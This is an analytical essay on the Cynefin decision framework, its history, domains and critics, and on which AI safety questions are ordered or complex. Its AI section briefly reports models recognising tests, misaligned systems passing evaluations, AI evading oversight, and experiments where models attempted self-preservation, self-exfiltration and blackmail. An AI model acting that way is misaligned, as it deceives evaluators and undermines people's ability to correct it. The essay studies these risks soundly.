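# The Cynefin framework and complexity-based strategy for advanced AI

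## The five domains of the Cynefin framework

The Cynefin framework (pronounced kuh-NEV-in) is a decision framework that sorts situations by the relation between cause and effect and prescribes a different order of work for each kind. In some situations, people should find out first and act afterwards; in others, they have to take a small action before there is anything to find out. Dave Snowden began developing the framework at IBM in 1999, and its main users are managers and public officials. *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making* (Snowden and Boone, 2007) mentions its use in counterterrorism work at the US defence research agency DARPA and in a Singapore government risk-scanning programme. The European Union's publications office published a field guide to crises (Snowden and Rancati, 2021) that is guided by the framework.

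Cynefin is a Welsh word, usually translated as "habitat" or "place". In *The new dynamics of strategy* (2003), the paper that set out the framework in detail, Kurtz and Snowden call this translation incomplete. They take the word to mean a person's many cultural, religious, geographic and tribal roots, which shape what people do in ways they are never fully aware of.

### Where it came from

The Cynefin framework began when IBM asked Snowden to write down what he knew and put it on the company intranet, so that colleagues could use it without him. In a foreword to a Japanese book, which his later company, Cognitive Edge, posted as *a forward to a cynefin book*, he explains why he thought this would go badly. People know more than they can say and say more than they can write down, so writing always loses something. He also expected some colleagues to take the credit when his ideas worked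 and blame him when they didn't, and he preferred to share with people who would talk to him first. Much of what he knew came to him only when a situation called for it. He also noticed that informal networks kept the formal organisation running, and he didn't think a database could replace them.

The first version was a two-by-two grid about learning and communities inside a firm. It became a general theory of decisions after the economist Max Boisot introduced Snowden to complexity theory, the study of how patterns arise when many things interact. The prescribed sequences came out of an argument with Stephen Haeckel, an IBM colleague whose idea that a firm should sense what is happening around it and respond had a following. As Snowden tells it in Cognitive Edge's *The Origins of Cynefin* (2012), Haeckel could not see why anyone would separate systems that experts can come to know from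 systems that nobody can know in advance. Snowden got frustrated and drew the framework on the wall, with a separate sequence for each domain. He maintained that Haeckel's approach would work only where analysis could succeed. This is only Snowden's side of the story, but it shows that he was arguing against using one method everywhere.

Cynthia Kurtz, a researcher at IBM, began working with Snowden on the framework in 2001. It is often called "Snowden's framework", which understates her contribution. In *Whose truths are these?* (2011), a post on her blog Story Colored Glasses, she recalls writing most of the text of the 2003 paper and describes herself as a co-creator of the version of the framework in it, while crediting Snowden with the domain names. Snowden agreed in a comment on the post that the 2003 paper was a joint creation. The 2007 article, which he wrote with the consultant Mary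 Boone for the *Harvard Business Review*, brought the framework to general business readers.

### Three assumptions, and order without a director

Kurtz and Snowden begin with three assumptions they find everywhere in management and policy. They accept that each holds in some settings but dispute that any holds in all.

The assumption of order is that human affairs contain stable links between cause and effect, which people can discover and test. If so, studying past success yields a "best practice" for the future, and there must be one right way of doing things. The assumption of rational choice is that people choose so as to minimise pain or maximise pleasure, so whoever controls the rewards and penalties can manage their behaviour. The assumption of intentional capability is that anyone who acquires the means to do something intends to do it. More loosely, it leads people to treat others'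 actions as deliberate while accepting that their own can be accidental.

Kurtz and Snowden's example of the third is the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy received two Soviet letters in quick succession, one conciliatory and one hard-line, and could not think of a sensible reason for a government to send both. They say linguists solved the puzzle by working out that Khrushchev and the Politburo had written separate letters, so there was no single intention behind the two.

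Dropping the first assumption does most of the work in the framework. It would be natural to think that a situation without discoverable order is simply a mess. Kurtz and Snowden say there is another kind of order, which arises from the interaction of many entities while nobody directs it. Three simple rules are enough to make simulated birds flock on a computer. Termites build elaborate nests by reacting to chemical traces, and no termite has the plan. The authors named this kind of order "un-order", on the model of "undead", to suggest something neither ordered in the usual sense nor disordered. (*Cynefin Domains*, a page of the framework's own wiki, now marks the word as deprecated.)

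Their story about some West Point graduates who were asked to run a kindergarten's playtime best shows what this means for a person in charge. The graduates prepared thoroughly, setting objectives and drawing up backup plans, but when they tried to order the children's play accordingly, they got chaos. Then they watched the teachers, who had an aim but no plan of the kind the graduates had made. The teachers allowed a degree of freedom at the start, then stepped in to encourage some patterns of play and break up others.

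Kurtz and Snowden also tell of a group of US marines who visited the New York Mercantile Exchange in 1995 and lost to the traders on trading simulators. The traders later visited the marines' base and beat them at war games too. Kurtz and Snowden attribute this to the traders' skill at spotting patterns, whereas the marines had learned to collect data and reason from it. They may be right, but a second-hand story about two groups can't rule out other explanations, such as quick reactions or a taste for risk, so such cases are better treated as illustrations of the idea than as evidence for it. Kurtz and Snowden themselves place the framework's value more in its effect on the people who use it than in logical argument or empirical proof.

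They also warn against the opposite mistake of deciding that everything is complex. Order and un-order occur together in almost any real situation, as planned and unplanned streets do in an old city, and separating them is an aid to thinking.

### The five domains

Four of the domains each have a prescribed sequence of actions. The fifth, in the middle of the diagram, is for situations where people do not know which of the other four they are in. The domains' names have changed several times.

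| Current name | Earlier names | Sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Known, simple, obvious | Sense–categorise–respond |
| Complicated | Knowable | Sense–analyse–respond |
| Complex | (unchanged) | Probe–sense–respond |
| Chaotic | (unchanged) | Act–sense–respond |
| Confusion | Disorder | None: split the situation into parts |

The first domain names to be replaced were "known" and "knowable". Boisot objected that they mixed up what a system is like with what people know about it, and Snowden replaced them with "simple" and "complicated", though Kurtz still preferred the original pair in 2011. The names "clear" and "confused" date from 2020. In The Cynefin Co's *Cynefin St David's Day 2020 (1 of 5)* (2020), Snowden explains that "confused" replaced "disorder" because people too easily mistook "disorder" for chaos.

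In the clear domain, any reasonable person can see what causes what and therefore what to do. Snowden and Boone give the example of a borrower who pays less than the amount due. An employee notices the shortfall (sense), looks up in the loan documents how the lender treats partial payments (categorise), and then refuses the money or applies it as the terms require (respond). Nobody needs to debate the decision, and a firm can automate most of the process. This is the only domain where "best practice" is an accurate term. The danger is complacency, because best practice is based on past experience, and people who have followed a rule successfully for years may be the last to notice that conditions have changed.

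In the complicated domain, the link between cause and effect is as real as in the clear domain, but finding it takes expertise or analysis. A motorist who hears the engine knocking knows that something is wrong but needs a mechanic to identify the fault. There are often several good answers. A team of geologists looking for oil may find more than one place worth drilling, so Snowden and Boone speak here of good practice rather than best practice. The person who decides usually can't check the analysis, so the decision depends heavily on trust in the experts. Kurtz and Snowden think habits of thought are most dangerous in this domain, because a small error in an assumption can lead to a false conclusion that is hard to trace and may go unnoticed. The clear and complicated domains together make up the ordered side of the framework.

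Snowden and Boone illustrate the difference between the complicated and complex domains with a Ferrari and the Brazilian rainforest. The car has many parts, but it is static and is the sum of those parts, so an expert mechanic can take it apart and reassemble it without changing anything. No one can take the rainforest apart to see how it works and then restore it, because whenever a species dies out, the weather shifts or a farm project diverts a stream, conditions change for everything else.

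In the complex domain, cause and effect exist, but people can identify them only afterwards. Kurtz and Snowden call this "retrospective coherence". Once a pattern has formed, the path to it looks logical, but other patterns could have formed and would have looked just as logical. The lessons of a past success can therefore mislead, because they reflect only the path that happened to occur. Observing the system changes it, so Kurtz and Snowden say that every diagnostic is also an intervention.

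The sequence therefore starts with a probe, a small intervention to see how the system reacts. People watch what follows (sense), then strengthen the patterns they want and disrupt the ones they don't (respond). In 1995 Pierre Omidyar offered an item for sale on his personal website. The idea became popular with buyers and sellers, and the page grew into eBay. Sellers there later tried listing a car, and car sales became popular too. If nobody had bid for Omidyar's item, he would have lost very little. Snowden and Boone call for "safe to fail" experiments of this kind.

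Their other example, from the film *Apollo 13*, fits less well. Engineers on the ground receive a pile of materials matching what the astronauts have aboard, and must find a solution or the crew will die. None of them knows beforehand what will work, so they improvise until something does. One could argue that this is a complicated problem under time pressure, since plastic and tape behave predictably. In any case, the engineers could experiment because they were on the ground, working with a close enough copy of the real situation. A failed attempt there wasted a few minutes, while a failure in the spacecraft could have killed all three astronauts.

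In the chaotic domain there is no usable pattern and no time to look for one. The attacks of 11 September 2001 are an example. A leader has to act first to restore some stability, then sense where it has returned and where it is still missing, and then respond to move the situation into complexity, where probing becomes possible. Top-down commands suit this domain but work badly elsewhere. Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, won praise for his directives during the crisis, but Snowden and Boone note that the same style drew wide criticism in his ordinary work as mayor.

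Confusion is the state of not knowing, or not agreeing, which domain applies. According to Kurtz and Snowden, people then pull the problem towards the domain that suits them. Those who like stable order want to make or enforce rules, experts want more research and data, politicians want more contacts, and would-be dictators want absolute control. The more the issue matters, the harder everyone pulls. Snowden and Boone recommend breaking the situation into parts and assigning each part to one of the other domains. Their example is Palatine, Illinois, where a gunman murdered seven people in a restaurant in 1993. Walter Gasior, the deputy police chief, had to calm the first panic through the media (chaotic), keep the department's routine work going (clear), call in experts (complicated) and restore the town's confidence over the following weeks (complex). For that last task, he set up a forum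 where residents could share their fears and hear the facts. An expert's assurance that the town was safe might only have made residents lose trust in him.

### What makes a system complex

"Complex" in ordinary English often means no more than "very complicated". Snowden and Boone use it for systems with these characteristics:

- A large number of elements interact.
- The interactions are nonlinear, so that a minor change can have major consequences.
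- The system is dynamic and the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. Solutions arise from the circumstances, and nobody can impose them. This is what the literature calls emergence.
- The system has a history. Its elements evolve with one another and with their surroundings, and this evolution is irreversible.
- It may look orderly in retrospect, but hindsight does not give foresight, because the system and the conditions around it keep changing.
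- The elements and the system constrain one another. In an ordered system the system constrains the elements, and in a chaotic one there are no constraints.

The last item has since become the main way of defining the domains. *Cynefin Domains* gives the clear domain rigid constraints and the complicated domain governing constraints, which hold behaviour within known limits. The complex domain has "enabling" constraints, which shape what can happen without fixing the outcome, and the chaotic domain has no effective constraints. In The Cynefin Co's *Cynefin St David's 2021 (1 of 3)* (2021), Snowden compares order, complexity and chaos to solid, liquid and gas. A system needs energy to pass from one state to another, as water does to become steam.

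The list is loose as a definition, because it doesn't specify how many elements are enough or whether a system with four of the six characteristics counts. It is more useful to someone about to intervene, and for them the fourth item deserves more attention than it gets. If the evolution of a complex system is irreversible, nobody can completely undo a probe, even a harmless one. After Omidyar's experiment, some people had seen an online auction, and that couldn't be undone. Such an experiment is safe because the change it leaves behind is small enough to live with.

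Complex systems of people are harder to manage than those of birds or termites. Snowden and Boone point out that people can switch between identities without thinking about it, and that they base decisions more on past successes and failures than on definable rules. People can also deliberately push a system into a stable state where outcomes become predictable, so a complex situation need not stay complex.

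### Why advanced AI is a hard case

General-purpose AI systems can do a wide range of tasks, and developers build them largely through training rather than by writing rules for the behaviour they want. Alignment means making such a system pursue what its developers or users intend. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a survey of what researchers mean by control, cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that alignment, not intelligence itself, is the central challenge of advanced AI.

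Developers use evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do or tends to do, to look for alignment failures and dangerous abilities. The standard overview is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors and an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. Some evaluations are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Others check for a particular danger, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to make the system misbehave. Companies and governments rely partly on such results when they decide whether to release a model, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low.

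A system can pass its tests and still be misaligned. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), which applies an engineering method of accident analysis, describes two ways this could happen. Developers may have rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted and used tests that don't distinguish the two. Or training may have produced a system that has its own goal, behaves as intended during tests, and pursues that goal in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that models can now often recognise when they are being tested, and that this makes test results less trustworthy.

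People can repair most software failures after they happen, but some researchers fear that advanced AI could fail in a way that removes the means of repair. This is usually called loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes the international report's definition, which covers scenarios where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". People can still recover and learn if regaining control is extremely costly, but if it is impossible, the outcome is permanent and could be human extinction or a marginal existence under systems nobody can correct.

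*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes between active and passive loss of control, following an earlier edition of the international report. In the active kind, AI systems behave in ways that evade or oppose human oversight. A capable system with the wrong goal might do this because correction would interfere with that goal. In the passive kind, people hand over important decisions to AI systems because competitors do, or because they trust the systems, until the decisions are too complicated or opaque for anyone to oversee.

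Researchers disagree widely about how likely any of this is. The evidence so far comes mostly from controlled experiments in which, according to the Singapore document, models in specific circumstances have tried to preserve themselves, copy themselves out of their developers' reach, and blackmail people. The document treats these attempts as possible early warnings. The experiments show that such behaviour can arise, but they provide much less evidence about whether a system could succeed against people trying to stop it.

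Cynefin's advice for complex situations depends on people being able to fail and carry on, so even a modest chance of an irrecoverable failure is a problem for it. Snowden and Boone call failure "an essential aspect of experimental understanding", and they criticise leaders who cannot tolerate it. But in *The Origins of Cynefin*, Snowden describes a grid he drew in the mid-1990s, before the framework existed, in which people could learn by trying things only when they were "pretty certain" that their decisions would do no harm. Omidyar could be certain of that, but the developer of a powerful AI system may not be able to, because the system may recognise tests as tests. If the system and the society that uses it are complex in Snowden and Boone's sense, the developer cannot rely on analysis instead, because analysis in advance will not reveal what the system will do.

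## How a problem is assigned to a domain, and how far the assignment can be trusted

Cynefin's advice depends on first assigning the problem to the right domain. A group that mistakes a complicated problem for a complex one will run experiments when it could have asked an expert, and a group that makes the opposite mistake will trust an analysis that can't work. Snowden has used a long workshop procedure, which Kurtz and Snowden published in 2003, and a much quicker one, which he described on his company's blog in 2007. The two procedures rest on different ideas of what it means to assign a problem to a domain.

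### The 2003 workshop

Kurtz and Snowden call the long procedure contextualisation. The group builds the framework from its own material each time, in five steps:

1. **Collect items.** The group takes a theme and gathers anything that bears on it, such as events, products, beliefs, communities and anecdotes. The items should be varied and concrete.
2. **Describe the corners.** People discuss the four extremes of an empty space on the wall. In one corner everyone knows the right answer, in another an expert would know it, in another the situation becomes clear only in retrospect, and in the last there is no right answer. If they can, they find an item that exemplifies each.
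3. **Place the items.** There are still no lines on the wall. Participants imagine that elastic bands tie each item to the four corners, put it where the pulls balance, and check its position against the others.
4. **Draw the boundaries.** The group draws lines between the items that clearly belong to one domain or another. This can leave a large area in the middle.
5. **Argue over the middle.** The group pulls the lines inwards to shrink that area. Where a line runs through an item, they split the item into two, three or four parts. This takes a lot of discussion, because they have to reach a consensus.

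Kurtz and Snowden prefer to collect the items from stories rather than opinions, because they worry that people will repeat what they already believe. In one method, participants tell the history of their organisation backwards from the present, marking the points where a small event had large effects. They then invent two outcomes that seem inconceivable, one very good and one very bad, and work backwards from each until the invented history meets the real one. The items come from the turning points and the people and forces involved in them. Participants write on hexagonal notes because people tend to cluster hexagons but sort square notes into categories.

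People talk while they place the items. Some sorting methods require silence so that the loudest people don't dominate, but Kurtz and Snowden observe that people then just watch the boss. They prefer to have different levels of management do the exercise separately and to compare the results.

One group had to include at least one accident in each invented history. When it finished, those accidents were the only items in the chaotic domain, and a participant said, "We are being complacent, aren't we?" Kurtz and Snowden value this kind of result most. The group had learned about its own habits, but not how likely an accident was.

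The group doesn't check its placements against anything outside itself in any of the five steps. The exercise ends in consensus, which a group may reach fastest when its members all share a mistake. I doubt Kurtz and Snowden would consider this a flaw. They say, without asking which group is right, that if one group puts the internet's influence on globalisation in the complex domain and another puts it in the complicated domain, both will learn something about their own perspectives.

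### The quick version

In The Cynefin Co's *Safe-fail probes* (2007), Snowden asks the group to break a strategic issue into separate pieces until each clearly belongs to one domain. He allows half a day for the exercise, or an hour if time is short. He admits that sorting the pieces this way treats Cynefin as a categorisation framework. In 2003 he and Kurtz had distinguished strongly between categorising and sense-making, though they allowed some categorising once a group had built its own version of the framework.

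Ordered systems can be broken into parts, so Snowden treats difficulty in breaking an issue up as a good indication that it is complex. The group then asks different questions about the parts in each domain. For the clear parts, it decides who should do what by when, and how to measure success. For the complicated parts, it decides which experts or what kind of inquiry would find the answer, how long that would take and whether it is worth the cost. If an answer exists but would take too long to find, the group moves the problem to the complex domain. For the chaotic parts, which are rare, it decides how to stabilise the situation, either by imposing order or by gaining enough time for experiments. The complex parts are often the most numerous, and the group designs small experiments for them.

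The break-up test is useful, but it can go wrong in both directions. People who know nothing about cars may find no sensible way to divide Snowden and Boone's Ferrari into parts, but it would still be complicated. A group can also divide a complex problem on paper without making it less complex. The neuroscientist Kempermann (2017), in *Cynefin as Reference Framework to Facilitate Insight and Decision-Making in Complex Contexts*, uses the example of Parkinson's disease. Doctors can follow guidelines for basic diagnosis and usually start treatment with levodopa, which replaces missing dopamine. Later, specialists can adjust the treatment to the patient. These parts fit the ordered domains well enough. But the drug's effect varies between patients and wears off, and many genes each contribute a little. Nobody has a comprehensive model of the disease, and combining the solved parts doesn't produce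 one.

Snowden guards against some of this in The Cynefin Co's *Cynefin & perception* (2019). He tells users to change the size of the pieces until each fits one domain, but to stop dividing a complex problem once they have removed the ordered parts and anything they can temporarily treat as chaotic. This is sensible advice, but users can follow it only if they can already recognise an ordered part.

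### How situations move between domains

Even a correct placement can go out of date. Kurtz and Snowden describe ten movements between domains, and the most dangerous is the collapse from clear to chaotic, when people stay complacent about a settled routine until the system breaks. The collapse becomes more likely the longer the stable period lasts. Their example is the trial of Galileo. The Catholic Church let astronomers calculate as if the earth went round the sun, provided nobody said that it actually did. Kurtz and Snowden think this delayed the collapse of the Church's position and made it worse. Snowden and Boone recommend giving dissenters a channel, anonymous if necessary, to warn of growing complacency.

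After a collapse, people often accept a harsh order they would have refused before. Kurtz and Snowden call this imposition, and they don't always object to it. A good teacher can take control of a frantic classroom, and a police officer can calm a panicked crowd. But an imposed order tends to grow rigid and eventually break too. The alternative is to move from chaos into complexity by giving people several points to gather around. In a burning theatre, shouting that the blinking orange lights are above the exits helps anyone who can see a light, while shouting to come to the back of the theatre helps only those who know where the back is.

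Movement between the complicated and complex domains is less disruptive. In exploration, which moves from complicated to complex, managers loosen central control so that people can form new connections, and watch without interfering. In the opposite direction, they select patterns that have become stable and put them into a form the organisation can use. Kurtz and Snowden call this "just-in-time transfer", after the manufacturing practice of bringing in parts only when they are needed. IBM's services division had 50 to 60 official knowledge communities and many tens of thousands of private ones. The official communities could draw on the private ones as long as they didn't disturb them.

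It is hard to tell when a pattern in the complex domain is stable enough to transfer. According to Kurtz and Snowden, such patterns can repeat for a time and then stop, and nobody can inspect their sources. Anyone who transfers a pattern therefore takes the risk that it will stop. People may also cross a boundary between domains without noticing. Kurtz and Snowden compare one type of boundary to a high plateau in mist, where walkers lose their sense of direction and walk off a cliff.

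### Fixed, governing and enabling constraints

The movements are easier to understand through the connections that hold a system together, which the 2003 paper describes. In the clear domain, a central director has strong connections to the parts, but the parts are only weakly connected to each other. In the complicated domain, both kinds of connection are strong. In the complex domain, the centre's connections are weak but those among the parts are strong, so patterns can form without anyone directing them. In the chaotic domain, both kinds are weak, and patterns don't form on their own.

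Snowden later described the domains in terms of constraints. The clear domain has fixed, or rigid, constraints, such as rails. The complicated domain has governing constraints, such as a speed limit, which lets drivers choose any speed below it. The complex domain has enabling constraints. eBay's early rules are a good example, although Snowden and Boone call them "barriers". Sellers had to deliver quickly and describe the goods honestly, buyers had to pay on time, and they all rated one another. These rules made it easier to trade with strangers but left open what people would trade.

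If constraints distinguish the domains, people can move a problem from one domain to another by changing its constraints. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a paper about reviewing code written with AI tools, applies this idea to software. At the start of a project, nobody knows exactly what users need, which unusual cases matter or how the requirements will change. An executable specification states the requirements precisely enough for a computer to check them. According to the paper, this narrows the problem until analysis can handle it, which moves it from the complex domain to the complicated one. But a precise specification can still be wrong. If users hate a program that meets its specification perfectly, the team has solved a complicated problem but still faces the complex one of finding out what users need.

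### A property of the world, or of what people know?

Kurtz and Snowden write that the framework has "three ontological states": order, complexity and chaos. Ontology is about what exists, so on this reading a rainforest is complex whether or not anyone is studying it. They also write that some situations inherently lack order, however well someone investigates them. But they call the framework phenomenological, meaning that they care most about how people perceive and make sense of situations, and they say that it is not about "objective" reality. They were aware of this tension and reported that they were working on a clearer separation between how things are and what people know, while maintaining that the two are interwoven whenever people make sense of something.

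In *Cynefin & perception*, Snowden takes a realist position, though he doesn't require users to share it. He thinks that how things are, how people know them and how people perceive them never fully match. Yet the test he offers on the same page depends only on what people know. If the evidence supports competing hypotheses about what to do next, and nobody can settle the matter before the decision is due, the situation is complex. If the experts agree, there is a strong case for treating it as complicated. Snowden and Boone have a similar test: when the right answer is elusive and the decision has to rest on incomplete data, the situation is probably complex. By tests like these, a later deadline could turn a complex problem into a complicated one, whereas a rainforest would stay complex whatever the deadline.

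Suppose a machine in a factory keeps stopping, the engineers disagree about the cause, and the manager has to decide by Friday what to do. The situation is complex by Snowden's 2019 test, so the manager should try some small changes. But the cause could be a worn part that fails when it gets hot. In that case the only problem is that nobody knows the cause yet. A better engineer or another week would probably solve that, so either is worth paying for. Once someone has replaced the part, the manager can stop thinking about it. Or the cause could be the operators, who change how they run the machine whenever management changes their targets. Another week of studying the machine wouldn't help then, and if one of the small changes works, the manager has to keep watching, because the operators will adapt to that as well.

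The evidence on Friday could be the same in both cases. The manager can just try something if a failed trial would lose an hour's production. But if it could destroy the factory, the manager badly needs to know whether waiting would help, and the 2019 test doesn't show whether it would.

Mistaking a complicated problem for a complex one can do serious damage. Nobody should find out how much weight a bridge can carry by driving heavier and heavier lorries across it when an engineer could calculate the answer. Kempermann thinks this kind of mistake does little damage, while mistaking a complex problem for a complicated one can be dire. That may be true in much of biomedical research, where an unnecessary experiment often wastes some time and money.

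*The Specification as Quality Gate* addresses the objection that software can't be complex, since a program given the same inputs and state does the same thing, and cause and effect are therefore always knowable in principle. The paper replies that the complexity lies in the problem the software is meant to solve, not in how the program runs. It may not need to concede that the running program isn't complex. Kurtz and Snowden illustrate order without a director with flocking birds, which were a computer simulation with three simple rules. By their standard, a system can follow fixed rules and still produce patterns of the complex kind.

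I think it works best to assign a domain to a question someone asks about a system, rather than to the system itself. In Kempermann's example, a diabetic who measures blood glucose to choose the next insulin dose is in a simple context, while a scientist studying the same glucose level is in a complex one. But Kempermann adds that the patient's routine can fail, because the body is complex even while the patient is treating it as simple.

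### Objections from critics, and a statistician's support

Williams and Hummelbrunner (2010) object that terms such as "known", "knowable", "sense" and "categorise" are ambiguous. Kurtz and Snowden had already answered part of this objection by explaining that "known" means known to the organisation or society, whichever is relevant. For example, an employee who has never read the company's policy on travel to Iceland still knows that it can be found.

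The names "known" and "knowable" have been replaced, but the ambiguity remains. Snowden and Boone associate the complicated domain with "known unknowns" and the complex domain with "unknown unknowns", whereas Kempermann uses "known unknowns" for the complex domain. Two colleagues who had each read a different one of these articles could therefore agree that they faced known unknowns but disagree about whether to consult experts or start experimenting. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) describes Cynefin as a way of categorising degrees of uncertainty, as if the domains lay along a single scale. Kurtz and Snowden had specifically rejected that reading. For them, the two ordered domains differ in how much people already know, while the complex and chaotic domains differ in whether patterns can form.

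Other critics say that the framework needs a more rigorous foundation. Product on Purpose's *Cynefin* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of thinking tools, cites a critique that calls it "a-theoretical" and accuses it of not reflecting on what exists or what people can know. This is unfair to the 2003 paper, which does a good deal of both. A better complaint is that users still have no way to measure which domain they are in. Corazza and Lenti (2021), in *Diagnostic Reasoning in Internal Medicine. Cynefin Framework Makes Sense of Clinical Complexity*, suggest that doctors could assign patients to domains with a score for clinical complexity, but say that no universally accepted score exists. They like Cynefin as a way of thinking about complexity, but don't think it offers concrete clinical solutions.

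Firestone and McElroy, who write about knowledge management, argue that Cynefin is a model of sense-making and not a full model of how organisations manage and process knowledge. Kurtz and Snowden could accept this, since they call Cynefin a sense-making framework and say it has outgrown its origins in knowledge management. But the criticism still has some force, because a group that decides a problem is complex has made a claim that could be false, and the workshop has no step for checking it.

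The statistician Simon French gives the framework qualified support. In *Cynefin, statistics and decision analysis* (2013), he values it mainly because it helps analysts recognise which methods of analysis and modelling are likely to suit a situation. He started out as a convinced Bayesian, treating uncertainty as a degree of belief and giving it a probability, but came to think that some uncertainties call for other treatment. An analyst might vary the assumptions to see whether the answer changes, or the people involved might need to talk until they know what they mean. He also sees Cynefin as building on older work, including Rittel and Webber's on planning problems.

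French (2015), in *Cynefin*, contrasts Bayesians, who have usually held that people should either put a probability on an uncertainty or resolve it through discussion, with followers of the economist Frank Knight, who think that probability can handle risk but not uncertainty proper. A strict Bayesian could accept that nobody can predict a complex system and still want to assign probabilities before choosing an experiment. French's case for Cynefin doesn't depend on settling whether complexity is in the world, because he wants the framework only to lead an analyst to a suitable method.

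### Do users agree, and do they decide better?

There is very little evidence on whether two people would put the same problem in the same domain. The best available evidence is in *Amidst Uncertainty* (Kemell, Ventilä and colleagues, 2019). One of the authors had founded a software start-up in Finland and kept a video diary of decisions for six months. The founder and a second author then separately assigned 136 of these decisions to domains, and agreed on 89 (65.4%). After reading the founder's reasons for the other 47, the second author accepted the founder's choice on 25, and a third author helped to settle the remaining 22.

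Some of that agreement must be due to chance. Kemell and colleagues don't correct for this, but a rough correction is possible. If both authors used each domain about as often as it appears in the final list, they would have agreed on a little over a third of the decisions by chance. The corrected agreement is then roughly 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is clearly better than guessing, but not good enough to let one person's placement decide anything important. The study also had only two raters, one of whom had made the decisions.

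The founder knew the business so well that some decisions seemed simple to the founder but complicated to the other author. Ratings also depended on the level of detail. The decision to look for funding was simple, but the work of getting it could be anything from simple to chaotic. Both observations fit the idea that a domain depends on who is asking and what they are asking. Kemell and colleagues also mistakenly describe Cynefin as based on the assumptions of order, rational choice and intentional capability, which Kurtz and Snowden wrote their paper to challenge. If researchers who publish on the framework can make this mistake, managers who have only an hour to spend on it probably will too.

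In the final list, 63 decisions were simple, 46 complicated, 21 complex and none chaotic. The other six of the 136 are probably the decisions about personal time management discussed under disorder. Cognitive Edge's *Is software development complex* reports on a larger exercise in the same industry, in which more than 300 people involved in Agile software development sorted their own tasks and topics. The largest share ended up in the complex domain, though the post gives no percentages. The items differed from the start-up's, so the results don't strictly conflict. But Agile treats software projects as complex, so the second result matches what the participants had already learned. They also put "arguing about coding standards" in the chaotic domain, which suggests that some of them were using "chaotic" in its everyday sense.

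A study of a Danish hospital partly tests the prescribed sequences. In *Make it complicated*, Storkholm, Mazzocato and Savage (2019) studied an obstetrics and gynaecology department that had to cut its beds by 36% and its staff and budget by 10%. They observed it for more than 250 hours over three years, interviewed 30 people and identified 53 improvement projects. Using Cynefin with another leadership framework, they judged 34% of the situations to be simple, 38% complicated and 28% complex. They made these judgements together, so there is no figure for agreement between independent raters.

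The managers followed the prescribed sequence in only six of the 53 projects, and in none of the 15 complex ones. In 92% of cases they began with analysis, mapping the patient's path through the department, whatever the domain. The department made its cuts without evidence of harm to quality or patients' experience. Storkholm and colleagues conclude that the decision processes in their framework had "poor empirical support", and recommend analysing first and then choosing a sequence.

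This is awkward for Cynefin, because starting with analysis worked well enough in situations where people are supposed to start with a probe. It doesn't refute the framework, since the managers weren't trying to follow Cynefin, no comparable department probed first, and the study included only changes that the department had actually made, so failures may be missing. Storkholm and colleagues also suggest that the whole round of analysis became the start of a larger process of probing. That could make the result consistent with the framework, but if a long analysis can count as a probe, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the sequence.

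It is an open question whether people decide better with Cynefin than without it. Product on Purpose looked for a controlled or comparative study and found none. Its entry isn't fully reliable, since it attributes to Corazza and Lenti a sentence about missing scientific proof that isn't in their article. The start-up and hospital studies don't answer the question either, because both applied the framework to decisions that other people, or the researchers themselves, had already made.

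Kurtz and Snowden might say that this is the wrong standard, since they place the framework's value less in empirical verification than in its effect on how people make sense of things and decide. But researchers could measure that effect. They could teach Cynefin to half of a group of similar teams and an ordinary checklist to the other half, give every team the same problem, and ask judges to rate the decisions without knowing which method each team had learned. Kurtz and Snowden instead report that, in their experience, participants expressed surprise at the end of nearly every workshop. That is some evidence that people came to see their problem differently, but a wrong placement could have surprised them just as much.

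## Which parts of AI safety are ordered and which are complex

AI safety ranges from deciding who may copy a file to guessing how rival companies will react to each other, so it doesn't fit into a single Cynefin domain. The specific questions people have to answer before they act are easier to sort. Most of the placements in the table are based only on Snowden and Boone's definitions. Two draw on Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, AI safety researchers who use general complexity science rather than Cynefin to describe both neural networks and the AI research community as complex systems.

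| Question | Domain | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May this person copy the model? | Clear | A list settles it | Applied here |
| When is the incident report due? | Clear | A deadline settles it | Applied here |
| How much computing went into training? | Complicated | Engineers can calculate it | Applied here |
| Does this software component meet its specification? | Complicated | Experts can prove or test it | *The Specification as Quality Gate* |
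| Does the model have a known dangerous ability? | Complicated | Specialists know what to look for | Applied here |
| What else will a model learn from its training? | Complex | The network organises itself during training | Hendrycks and Woodside |
| What will many AI agents do together? | Complex | Each one reacts to the others | Applied here |
| How will rival developers respond? | Complex | Each acts on what it expects of the rest | Applied here, extending Hendrycks and Woodside |
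| How will the public react? | Complex | The reaction depends on history, and people try to steer it | Applied here |

### Questions with a rule or a method

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. If a company keeps a list of who may copy the weights, someone can approve or refuse a request in seconds by checking the list. Similarly, if a rule requires a report within 72 hours of a serious incident, anyone who knows when the incident happened can work out when the report is due.

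Deciding whether an event counts as a "serious incident" may need an expert, which makes that question complicated. Nobody can be sure how a new reporting deadline will change companies' behaviour, because a strict one might lead them to classify fewer events as incidents. The clear questions also carry the usual risk of complacency. For example, a company may have written its access list with human employees in mind, and an AI agent using an employee's password would pass every check on it.

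Estimating training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is an example of a complicated problem. For a standard language model, engineers estimate it as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Experts have to decide whether to count abandoned runs, or the computing that produced artificial training data, so their answers may differ somewhat, but they can all explain how they got their figure. There is no formula for working out from that figure how dangerous the model is.

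Testing for a known hazard is complicated too. Suppose a model might help someone break into a particular kind of computer system. Security specialists know what useful help would look like, so they can write the tasks and mark the answers. A pass is evidence only about that hazard, under the conditions they tested.

### Questions nobody can answer in advance

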